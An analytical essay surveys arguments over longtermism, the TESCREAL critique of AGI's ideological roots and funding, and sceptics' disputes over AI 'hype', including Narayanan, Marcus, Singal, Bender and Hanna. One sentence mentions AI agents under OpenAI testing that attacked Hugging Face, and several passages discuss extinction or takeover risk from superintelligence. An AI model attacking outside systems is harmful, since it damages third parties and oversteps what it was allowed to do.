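Longtermism comes in weaker and stronger forms. Thornley's *Summary* of a paper by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill explains that strong longtermists think the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. They make one claim about value and another about duty, and a person could accept the first without the second. A mother might agree that giving money to prevent extinction would do the most good, and still think she ought to spend it on her children.

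The longtermist argument starts from the size of the future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, point out that humanity has over 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species, and that the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years. An earlier draft adds the premise that all consequences matter equally.

An obvious objection to longtermism is that nobody can foresee what an action today will do in 200,000 years. The draft's replies include preventing extinction, speeding up progress, and paying for more research. Preventing extinction is the easiest to understand, because extinction is permanent, so preventing it affects everyone who would have lived later.

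Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first will certainly save a million people now, while the second will lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. Suppose also that, if humanity survives, 8 billion people will be alive at any time for the next 200,000 years, each living for 80 years.

- **Counting only people alive today,** the second programme saves 8 billion × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives on average, so the first is 125 times better.
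- **Counting future people too,** 100 million are born each year (8 billion ÷ 80), which makes 20 trillion over 200,000 years. The second programme now saves about 20 million lives on average, so it is 20 times better.

The second count treats never being born as a loss, a view many people reject. At a 2023 event with Gebru, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said that studying population ethics was one reason they left longtermism, because the arguments turned out weaker than they had hoped.

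Torres also cited an estimate that there could be 10^58 future people. With that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^50 would be worth 100 million lives, and almost any sacrifice could seem justified. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan replies that philosophers in these movements generally treat such results as paradoxes and try to find out what went wrong.

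### From eugenics to AGI

In 2024 Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal *First Monday*. The acronym covers seven movements:

| Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to enhance human bodies and minds radically |
| Extropianism | An organised form of transhumanism from the 1990s, keen on settling space and creating new kinds of minds |
| Singularitarianism | Help to bring about an AI that rapidly makes itself far more intelligent than people |
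| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Merge with technology, spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | Learn to reason and decide better; the community grew up around the forum LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | Use evidence and reason to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Improve the far future |

The paper's main historical claim is that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. At the Truthdig event, Torres and Gebru described the connection roughly as follows:

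1. Early eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children.
2. Some of them hoped to go further and create a species superior to humans, and so developed transhumanism.
3. Genetic engineering and other new technologies later suggested faster ways to change people, and the modern transhumanist movement formed around 1990.
4. People close to that movement took up AGI. The Cosmist Ben Goertzel, whose 2007 book popularised the term, wanted to create posthumans.
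5. Others from the same circles founded, funded or inspired the leading AI companies.

The second step has good support. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) notes that Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist. Direct evidence also supports part of the last step. Sam Altman has credited LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

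In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres goes further, saying that the AGI race emerged to fulfil "the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". This leaves out a lot, since the Dartmouth workshop and I. J. Good's idea of self-improving machines both came decades before the 1990s, when Torres says the movement began. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the account is "highly polemical" and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder" and that more and more people are using the framework. The framework's popularity doesn't make its history right, but Torres could also reply that it took people with a mission to build companies around an old idea.

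DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page adds that the racism, ableism and sexism of the eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI and result in harmful systems. As evidence of these attitudes, Torres says that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, a co-author of *The Bell Curve*. That would be a good reason to criticise those longtermists, but it is weaker evidence about what causes the harm, because a company with no interest in creating posthumans can still sell a facial recognition program that fails on Black faces.

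### Who pays and who knows whom

Gebru and Torres put the seven movements into one acronym partly because the same names kept coming up. Torres gives the example of Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, was a close colleague of Goertzel and helped found longtermism. His Future of Humanity Institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru says people from the different movements also attend the same conferences.

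Gebru gives a similar account of the funding. Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel helped to fund DeepMind, which Google later bought. According to Gebru in 2023, Anthropic got hundreds of millions of dollars from billionaires in these movements, most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who turned out to have committed an enormous fraud. Religion News Service reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy, also backed the company. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company".

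These ties are real and worth knowing about, as is the Musk Foundation's donation to the institute behind the pause letter. But the ties are better evidence of how the companies began than of what drives them now. People who buy Anthropic's shares will presumably do so for profit rather than out of concern for the distant future.

Brennan says that large effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy split their grants between charities that mainly help people alive now and charities that mainly help people in the future. A list of donors and friends also doesn't show how much influence the donors have. To judge that, we would need to know what share of AI safety research depends on longtermist money, and how researchers' conclusions differ when someone else pays.

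### Ripples in the great sea of life

The most serious part of the charge is moral. Torres says that someone who thinks in terms of 10^58 people will find it easy to neglect the 1.3 billion now living in poverty. Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of the worst disasters of the twentieth century as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

Gebru thinks longtermism suits billionaires because it doesn't require them to give up their wealth or treat their workers better. By its logic, a man like Musk is too important to worry about racial discrimination in his factory when he could be saving humanity. It is hard to know whether he reasons this way, but the doctrine does offer him a convenient excuse.

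Torres also fears that longtermism could lead to violence. They left longtermism partly after reading about utopian movements in which people came to believe that a perfect future justified any means. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old who had called himself an "AI safetyist" and feared that AI would cause human extinction. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness, and people in AI safety overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Even if the charges are proved, the case would only partly fit Torres's fear, because the thought that everyone they know will die soon can drive people to desperate acts even if they don't care about anyone born in a million years.

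Brennan replies that Torres has found disturbing thought experiments but little disturbing behaviour. Ethicists argue about whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire, and nobody treats the question as a plan. Torres's most worrying practical example is Yudkowsky's support for a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries developing AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan points out that governments have weighed that kind of risk since 1945, and that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, which someone would have to enforce. This is a fair reply about enforcement, but a government should be very sure that an AI program is dangerous before risking nuclear war to stop it.

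### A family that disagrees about everything important

Yudkowsky wants the world to stop building advanced AI, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed. Gebru and Torres place both men in the same bundle of ideologies. Torres told Religion News Service that such quarrels are "family disputes" between people who "share most everything else", including the hope of colonising space.

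Brennan partly agrees. They suggest that an outsider might notice what Yudkowsky and Andreessen have in common, just as a medieval peasant would notice that American Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech. But Brennan goes to parties in the San Francisco area where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. Brennan also says that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people in AI safety think it could kill everyone or make them immortal.

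The shared background may explain why both men think AI is so important, but it can't explain why Yudkowsky warns of extinction, since the other man says the opposite. Explaining the warning requires looking at what Yudkowsky believes about AI.

*Against TESCREALISM* objects to grouping the movements together, because anyone can discredit an idea by grouping it with bad ones. The grouping isn't arbitrary for Bostrom, who belonged to several of the movements. But Brennan says it is not uncommon for an effective altruist to worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and many other effective altruists give their money to buy malaria nets. Rejecting a non-transhumanist's worry about AI because of what Huxley believed would be the genetic fallacy again.

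In a digest of the paper, Globaia reasonably answers this objection by noting that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and that the paper is about what drives the race to build AGI. But if people can take part in the race without holding the beliefs, knowing where the race came from doesn't explain why a particular researcher signed a warning.

### Worrying without the far future

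In the example of the two programmes, the second saves more people than the first only if future people are counted, because it reduces the risk of extinction so little. If it reduced the risk by more than one in 8,000, it would save over a million living people on average. If the risk is 10 percent, as Evan Hubinger estimates, reducing it to 9 percent would save about 80 million living people on average.

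Brennan therefore thinks that the disagreement is about facts, and that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". Brennan says that most people who worry about AI expect it to become dangerous soon, and that hardly anyone has devoted their life to a one-in-a-billion chance. Brennan cites no survey to support this, and Gebru remembers a counterexample. More than ten years before the 2023 event, someone told her that even a tiny chance of a hostile superintelligence made AI the most important thing to work on, because so many people would live in the future.

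Both could be right about different periods. When AGI seemed a century away, a person probably needed something like longtermism to devote a career to its risks. Someone who now expects AGI within five years could be motivated by concern for their own survival alone.

Longtermism still affects which disasters people fear most. If only people alive today count, a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of humanity is nearly as bad as one that kills everybody. For a longtermist, extinction is vastly worse, because the survivors of a lesser catastrophe could rebuild. This may help explain why some warnings stress extinction in particular, even though mass death would be reason enough for alarm.

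There is little direct evidence about whether the people issuing the warnings hold longtermist views. The interviews with signatories of the pause letter did not measure belief in longtermism, but so few of those signatories focused on extinction that longtermism is unlikely to explain most of the signatures. It would be better to survey AI researchers on whether they would be just as worried if they considered only people alive today.

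The best-known cases also fit the claim poorly. At the Truthdig event, Gebru said that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio had originally belonged to the bundle. She thought Bengio had changed after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and linked Hinton's position to his former student Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI. But a colleague can also change a scientist's mind with a good argument.

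People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes a tweet by Gebru saying that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle by writing about "rogue AI" and prominently citing people like Bostrom. If writing about the danger makes someone a member, everyone who warns of it is a member by definition, so membership can't explain why they warn.

Torres is perhaps the most surprising exception, because they reject longtermism completely and still fear that AGI will end humanity. They told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the AGI race is one in which our species is "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Torres defines the end of humanity more broadly than Hubinger does, since they also count the replacement of humans by posthumans. Brennan objects that a digital copy with Brennan's memories and personality might still be Brennan.

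### How a question gets onto the agenda

The argument from ideology is more convincing as an explanation of why so many people are discussing extinction at all. Torres remembers long conversations among longtermists about how to get powerful people, and scientists such as Hinton and Bengio, to take superintelligence seriously, which was a struggle at the time. By 2023 Hinton and Bengio were giving their own warnings, and companies with roots in the same community were building the most advanced models.

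Brennan is right that every social movement raises money, advises governments and courts influential people, but most movements don't have billionaires to help them. Gebru is also right that the people who label data for AI companies have no comparable support. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) make the related complaint that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications.

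If a vegetarian charity paid for most of the world's research on salmonella in chicken, that would explain why we knew much more about contaminated chicken than contaminated spinach. It would also be a good reason to pay for some research on spinach. But nobody could find out whether a particular chicken was safe by studying the charity's history.

The paper's recommendation doesn't depend on the history either. According to its abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific purpose, but nobody can properly test an undefined one such as AGI for safety. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to work on defined tasks. Many people who fear extinction could agree with that, since a program that only reads X-rays is unlikely to cause it.

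## Disagreements among sceptics over the word "hype"

Many people who distrust AI companies don't think "hype" describes what is wrong. Some find the word too mild, because it makes harm to workers and migrants sound like false advertising. Others think the word has led critics to deny that the tools are useful.

### If the exaggeration disappeared

Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, write as opponents of the AI industry. They agree that marketing departments and journalists constantly spread false claims, and they admire many of the people who call these claims hype. They define AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't. Their argument then runs:

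1. To call something hype is to make a technical claim, that a tool doesn't work as promised.
2. AI is also a set of political projects, in which people build and use tools for their own ends.
3. A tool can serve those ends even if it doesn't work as promised, and sometimes *because* it doesn't.
4. If all the hype vanished tomorrow, hardly any of the problems would go with it.

Their simplest case is propaganda, such as an AI-made picture of Donald Trump as pope. The picture doesn't depend on anyone overestimating the software, which did what its user wanted.

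Their second case is surveillance. The US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme uses AI to cancel the visas of non-citizens whose speech conflicts with American foreign policy. It will certainly flag some of the wrong people. But Blix and Glimmer think the government wants to deport many people and frighten the rest into silence, and that wrongful cancellations help with both, since anyone could be next. They point out that agents who came to arrest Mahmoud Khalil over a cancelled student visa arrested him even after learning that he was a permanent resident. They also compare police facial recognition to rubber bullets, which sometimes blind or kill people despite being labelled "non-lethal", a label nobody calls hype.

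Khalil's arrest is good evidence that those agents didn't care about a mistake, but weaker evidence that anyone wanted the software to make mistakes. The argument also fits ordinary policing less well. The Detroit police presumably wanted to catch the thief in their footage, and arresting Robert Williams didn't help them do it. A lawyer for someone in his position would want proof that the software performs worse than its makers claim.

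The third case is wages. When an executive says that AI will soon do a programmer's job, the statement is an advertisement to investors but a threat to the programmer. Blix and Glimmer compare the threat to the meetings at which employers warn staff against joining a union. It works even if the programmer only seems replaceable. The software doesn't have to match her work either, because companies often accept lower quality at a much lower price, as IKEA's customers do. For example, a licensed therapist might end up overseeing ten chat windows at once.

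However, a threat works only on people who believe it. If nurses can show that a chatbot misses symptoms, their hospital will find it harder to threaten them with replacement, so exposing hype can help workers bargain. It won't help where the employer already knows the product is worse and buys it because it is cheaper. Blix and Glimmer also give no figures for their prediction that AI will depress wages, an effect economists can measure.

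Some people who call AI a con already include this damage in the charge. *IA, la grande escroquerie* (Guillaud, 2025), a review of Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's book, reports that the two accuse the industry of using grand talk to hide how it replaces stable careers with gig work and runs down social services. The writer Cory Doctorow also treats AI mainly as a labour issue. In an interview for Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), he discusses the "reverse centaur", a person directed by a machine rather than assisted by one. Yet he thinks the remedy is to pop the financial bubble, which would mean deflating the claims that Blix and Glimmer consider beside the point. They admit they don't know which words would work better.

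### Powerful but slow

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, a different kind of sceptical essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who criticised the pause letter. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject treating AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent.

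Narayanan explained the reasoning in a lecture in Seoul in July 2026, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He told the audience, "We're not AI skeptics," and divided the spread of AI into four stages:

1. **Capabilities.** Researchers build better models, at present very quickly.
2. **Products.** Companies turn the models into something people can use, such as a coding agent.
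3. **Early adoption.** Users find out by trial and error which ways of working are reliable.
4. **Adaptation.** Organisations, training and laws change to suit the technology. He thinks this takes decades and has not really started, even in software engineering.

His main example is the factory. A steam engine used to drive all the machines through belts and gears. Owners at first just replaced the engine with an electric one, which didn't work well. They took 40 years to discover that they could put power wherever they needed it and rearrange the building around an assembly line.

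The finding that AI greatly increased coding but raised software releases by only 30 percent fits this account. But the tools are only a few years old, so the finding doesn't show that adaptation will take decades. AI might also speed up its own adoption, whereas electricity couldn't help anyone redesign a factory.

Slow adoption is a much better argument against mass unemployment next year than against an accident in a laboratory. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that existential threats are a valid worry and he is glad people study them, but that many bottlenecks stand between a more capable model and its effects, good or bad. The agents that attacked Hugging Face met few of these bottlenecks. OpenAI was still testing the agents, and no business had to reorganise before they could do damage.

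Narayanan says a sudden change in the pattern would break his framework, for instance if AI began to improve itself recursively. He isn't worried about this, and he argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But many people who warn of extinction expect such a change, so the framework mostly sets their scenario aside without refuting it. The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, though that would not make it false.

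Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5. To their credit, they called this "strange" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), because one product update shouldn't change anybody's view of where AI is heading.

Narayanan and Kapoor had also renamed their newsletter, formerly *AI Snake Oil*. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, asks what changed between "snake oil" and "normal", since she thinks AI still doesn't work as advertised. She objects that stories of doom and stories of normal progress both imply that people have no choice. Narayanan and Kapoor answer, in AI as Normal Technology's *at a glance*, that the old project dealt with dubious products already in use and the new one looks further ahead. The charge of fatalism also seems unfair, because Narayanan told Mounk that people have "a lot of collective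 agency" over what AI does to their professions. Watters's question about who holds the power is stronger, since factory workers had little say in where the owner put the assembly line.

Lee Vinsel, who coined "criti-hype", has come to find the subject dull. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a conference of historians that people are adopting AI in a very ordinary way. He says hype encourages them to experiment, but they keep using only what they find useful, and he thinks the tools have already proved useful for historical research. He makes one important exception for cases where managers impose a tool on their staff, because the staff's experience of it then counts for much less. This situation worries Blix and Glimmer.

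### Did the warnings speed up the race?

Gary Marcus has spent years arguing that AGI isn't close, but he also wants society to work much harder on safety. Even 10 or 20 years is "not a lot", he says. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, accuses people who warned of imminent AGI of bringing about what they feared:

1. They wanted to slow AI development down until someone could make it safe.
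2. To get attention, they said that language models would soon change everything.
3. This gave the companies free publicity and convinced officials that the models were vital to national survival.
4. The companies grew richer, and governments began using unreliable software in war.

Marcus's example is a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. According to Marcus, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted the use of the company's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in control. Hegseth then got a weaker contract from OpenAI's Sam Altman. Marcus thinks Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype".

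The "perhaps" is necessary because Marcus offers no evidence of what Hegseth had read or believed, and armies have usually wanted new technology even without prophecies about it. Marcus's better example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Altman credits with a part in the founding of OpenAI. So at least one person who warned of superintelligence did help to start the race, though nobody can say how much later it would have begun without him.

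Marcus's record as a forecaster is better than a quick reading suggests. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that language models broke the rules of chess, invented facts and struggled with unfamiliar situations. He saw no evidence that they could outcompete scientists and technologists except in menial work, such as autocomplete for coding. Some of these criticisms were out of date within about a year, as models completed programming tasks that take a skilled person hours and learned new games without instructions. But his forecast was that nobody would solve *all* these problems within two to three years, and that period doesn't end until 2028.

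### Singal and the charge of denial

In *AI Is Too Consequential For Half-Baked Lefty Critiques* (March 2026), the journalist Jesse Singal accuses left-wing critics of denying what AI can plainly do. He says that the chatbot Claude edits his drafts well in about four seconds and built him a small program as competently as someone he might have hired. He expects AI to destroy many jobs and thinks the left should be working out how to protect the people who lose them. He complains that the left instead argues about whether machines can really think, a question he considers irrelevant to people who have just lost their jobs to AI.

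Singal aimed his accusation of denial mainly at Bender and Hanna, after hearing them on Robert Wright's podcast, and admitted that he hadn't read their book. That seriously weakens the accusation, because the book approves of some uses of automation. Even Singal noticed that they acknowledge "here and there" that AI is good at a task.

In *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, Singal quotes several replies. One reader mocked him for looking at an upheaval worth trillions, run by the most powerful people alive, and concluding that the problem was how the left talks about it. The writer Osita Nwanevu argued that whether models think has practical consequences, because it helps to decide whether a model can be a doctor or only a tool for doctors. Singal answered that what matters is whether the model does the task as well as a paid person.

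Singal is right that one can measure this without a theory of mind. But nobody can test a model on every patient it will be used for, so knowing how it produces its answers helps us guess where it will fail. Nwanevu's question is therefore worth asking, even if "Can it think?" is a vague way to put it.

The writer Freddie deBoer asked whether it was denialism to point out that Amodei's predictions keep failing, that models still make things up, and that the promised gains don't appear in productivity statistics. These claims could turn out to be wrong, but they aren't denialism, because they are about results that people can check.

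Singal also cites layoffs at software companies as evidence of what AI can do. Hanna explained such layoffs differently in a Toronto talk in June 2026, according to System Malfunction's *A Discussion with Alex Hanna, Author of the AI CON* (2026). She said that Oracle had laid off 30,000 people to pay for data centres, and that other companies fire staff first and try to make the technology work later. If she is right, the layoffs reflect companies' budgets and hopes more than the software's abilities. Singal's account of his own drafts is better evidence, but it covers only one experienced writer who can tell good edits from bad ones.

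Some people dislike AI much more than Singal does but share his view of its abilities. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, Cecile (2026), a programmer who fears "terrible harm", addresses fellow critics as allies and warns them that "something very real is coming" and that boycotts won't stop it.

### No middle ground

Bender and Hanna have not moved towards the middle. In August 2026 Bender (2026) summed up her advice as a move away from it and "towards firm 'AI' resistance". She was introducing *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, an essay in which she and the journalist Decca Muldowney call it "untenable" to recognise the harms of these systems and still defend their responsible use (Bender and Muldowney, 2026). A month earlier, *Who's Responsible for "Responsible AI"?* (2026), an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater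 3000, had treated "harm reduction" as a new form of promotion.

Bender and Muldowney's best objection is to people who say that AI is dangerous for others but that they personally know how to use it. They ask how such users could know they are safe. Someone who is slowly losing a skill may find it hard to notice.

Bender and Muldowney's solution is to stop treating "AI" as one thing. Software that turns a scanned page into text is useful to researchers and reporters, and people who rely on it don't have to defend chatbots. This is sensible advice, but it makes their position less absolute than the word "resistance" suggests. Once people judge each tool separately, a chatbot that reliably finds errors in a program might be acceptable too. Bender and Muldowney would still object to the companies behind it and the harm it does to others, but these ethical objections would apply equally to a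 product that did everything its makers promised. In Toronto, Hanna called her own position "incredibly boring" and said people mistake her for an extremist.

They also refuse to ally with people who fear extinction. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes *The AI Con*, which calls those who predict doom and those who promise abundance "two sides of the same coin" because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. This doesn't fit campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligence, since they must think it can be prevented.

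In late April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on existential risk, which tested this refusal because he is a politician they might otherwise support. He told viewers that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". The panel included Max Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger, and two Chinese researchers, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Krueger thought a superintelligence would probably drive humans extinct, as humans have done to other species, while Zeng hoped that people could teach it to be altruistic.

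Bender and Hanna played clips from the panel on their podcast and discussed them with Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University. Maréchal had admired an event that Sanders held with union leaders a few weeks earlier. She objected to the panel's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, because everyone understands that people, not the bombs, decide how nuclear weapons are used.

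Progressives in Washington had suggested to Maréchal that the two camps should cooperate, since the same laws might reduce both discrimination and the risk of extinction. She replied that this is impossible because the risk of extinction "is made up". That doesn't follow, because a law that makes companies disclose their training data has the same effect whatever its supporters believe. Hanna herself praised a coalition of environmentalists, unions and Indigenous organisations that stopped a data centre in New York state, presumably for different reasons.

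Maréchal's argument about money is better. She said effective altruists are spending heavily on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. If a civil rights group allies with a much richer partner, the partner could easily end up choosing which laws to fight for.

### Making the charge testable

Some claims critics make in arguments about hype can't be tested. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, write that even flawless performance of a task would not make a system "intelligent". Like the octopus argument, this claim is compatible with any test result, so it can't show that a company has exaggerated what its product does.

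A testable charge of hype has to meet three conditions:

- **A named claim.** The accuser says who claimed what, and when. "AI is a con" doesn't qualify.
- **The evidence at the time.** The accuser compares the claim with what people could have known when it was made.
- **A result that would count against the charge.** The accuser can say what would show that the claim wasn't exaggerated.

Two of Hanna's remarks in the episode about Sanders come close enough to meeting these conditions that others can check them. One was about Krueger, and the other was about Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that day that AI would probably be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

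| | SWE-bench scores | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Named claim | Clark cited a rise from 2 to 93.9 percent on this programming test | Krueger said leading AI companies use AI to write "almost all of their code" |
| Hanna's charge | The scores don't carry over to real work | "That's bullshit" |
| Evidence at the time | OpenAI had found faulty tests, and models that had seen some of the answers | Krueger cited none in the clip |
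| What would count against the charge | Equally large gains on sound new tests and in finished software | Company records showing that AI writes most of the code |

The charge about SWE-bench held up. OpenAI had published its findings more than two months earlier, so Clark could have known about them, and the later study of software releases found a far smaller gain than one would expect from the scores. The 93.9 percent score was therefore poor evidence for Clark's forecast, though this doesn't show that the forecast is wrong or that the models can't program.

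The charge against Krueger did not hold up. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, the month in which Hanna called Krueger's claim bullshit. The figure is Anthropic's own, covers only one laboratory and falls somewhat short of "almost all". It also doesn't measure how much of the planning people did. But Krueger's claim was roughly right for at least one leading company, so it was not bullshit. Hanna was right, though, to ask Krueger what his evidence was.
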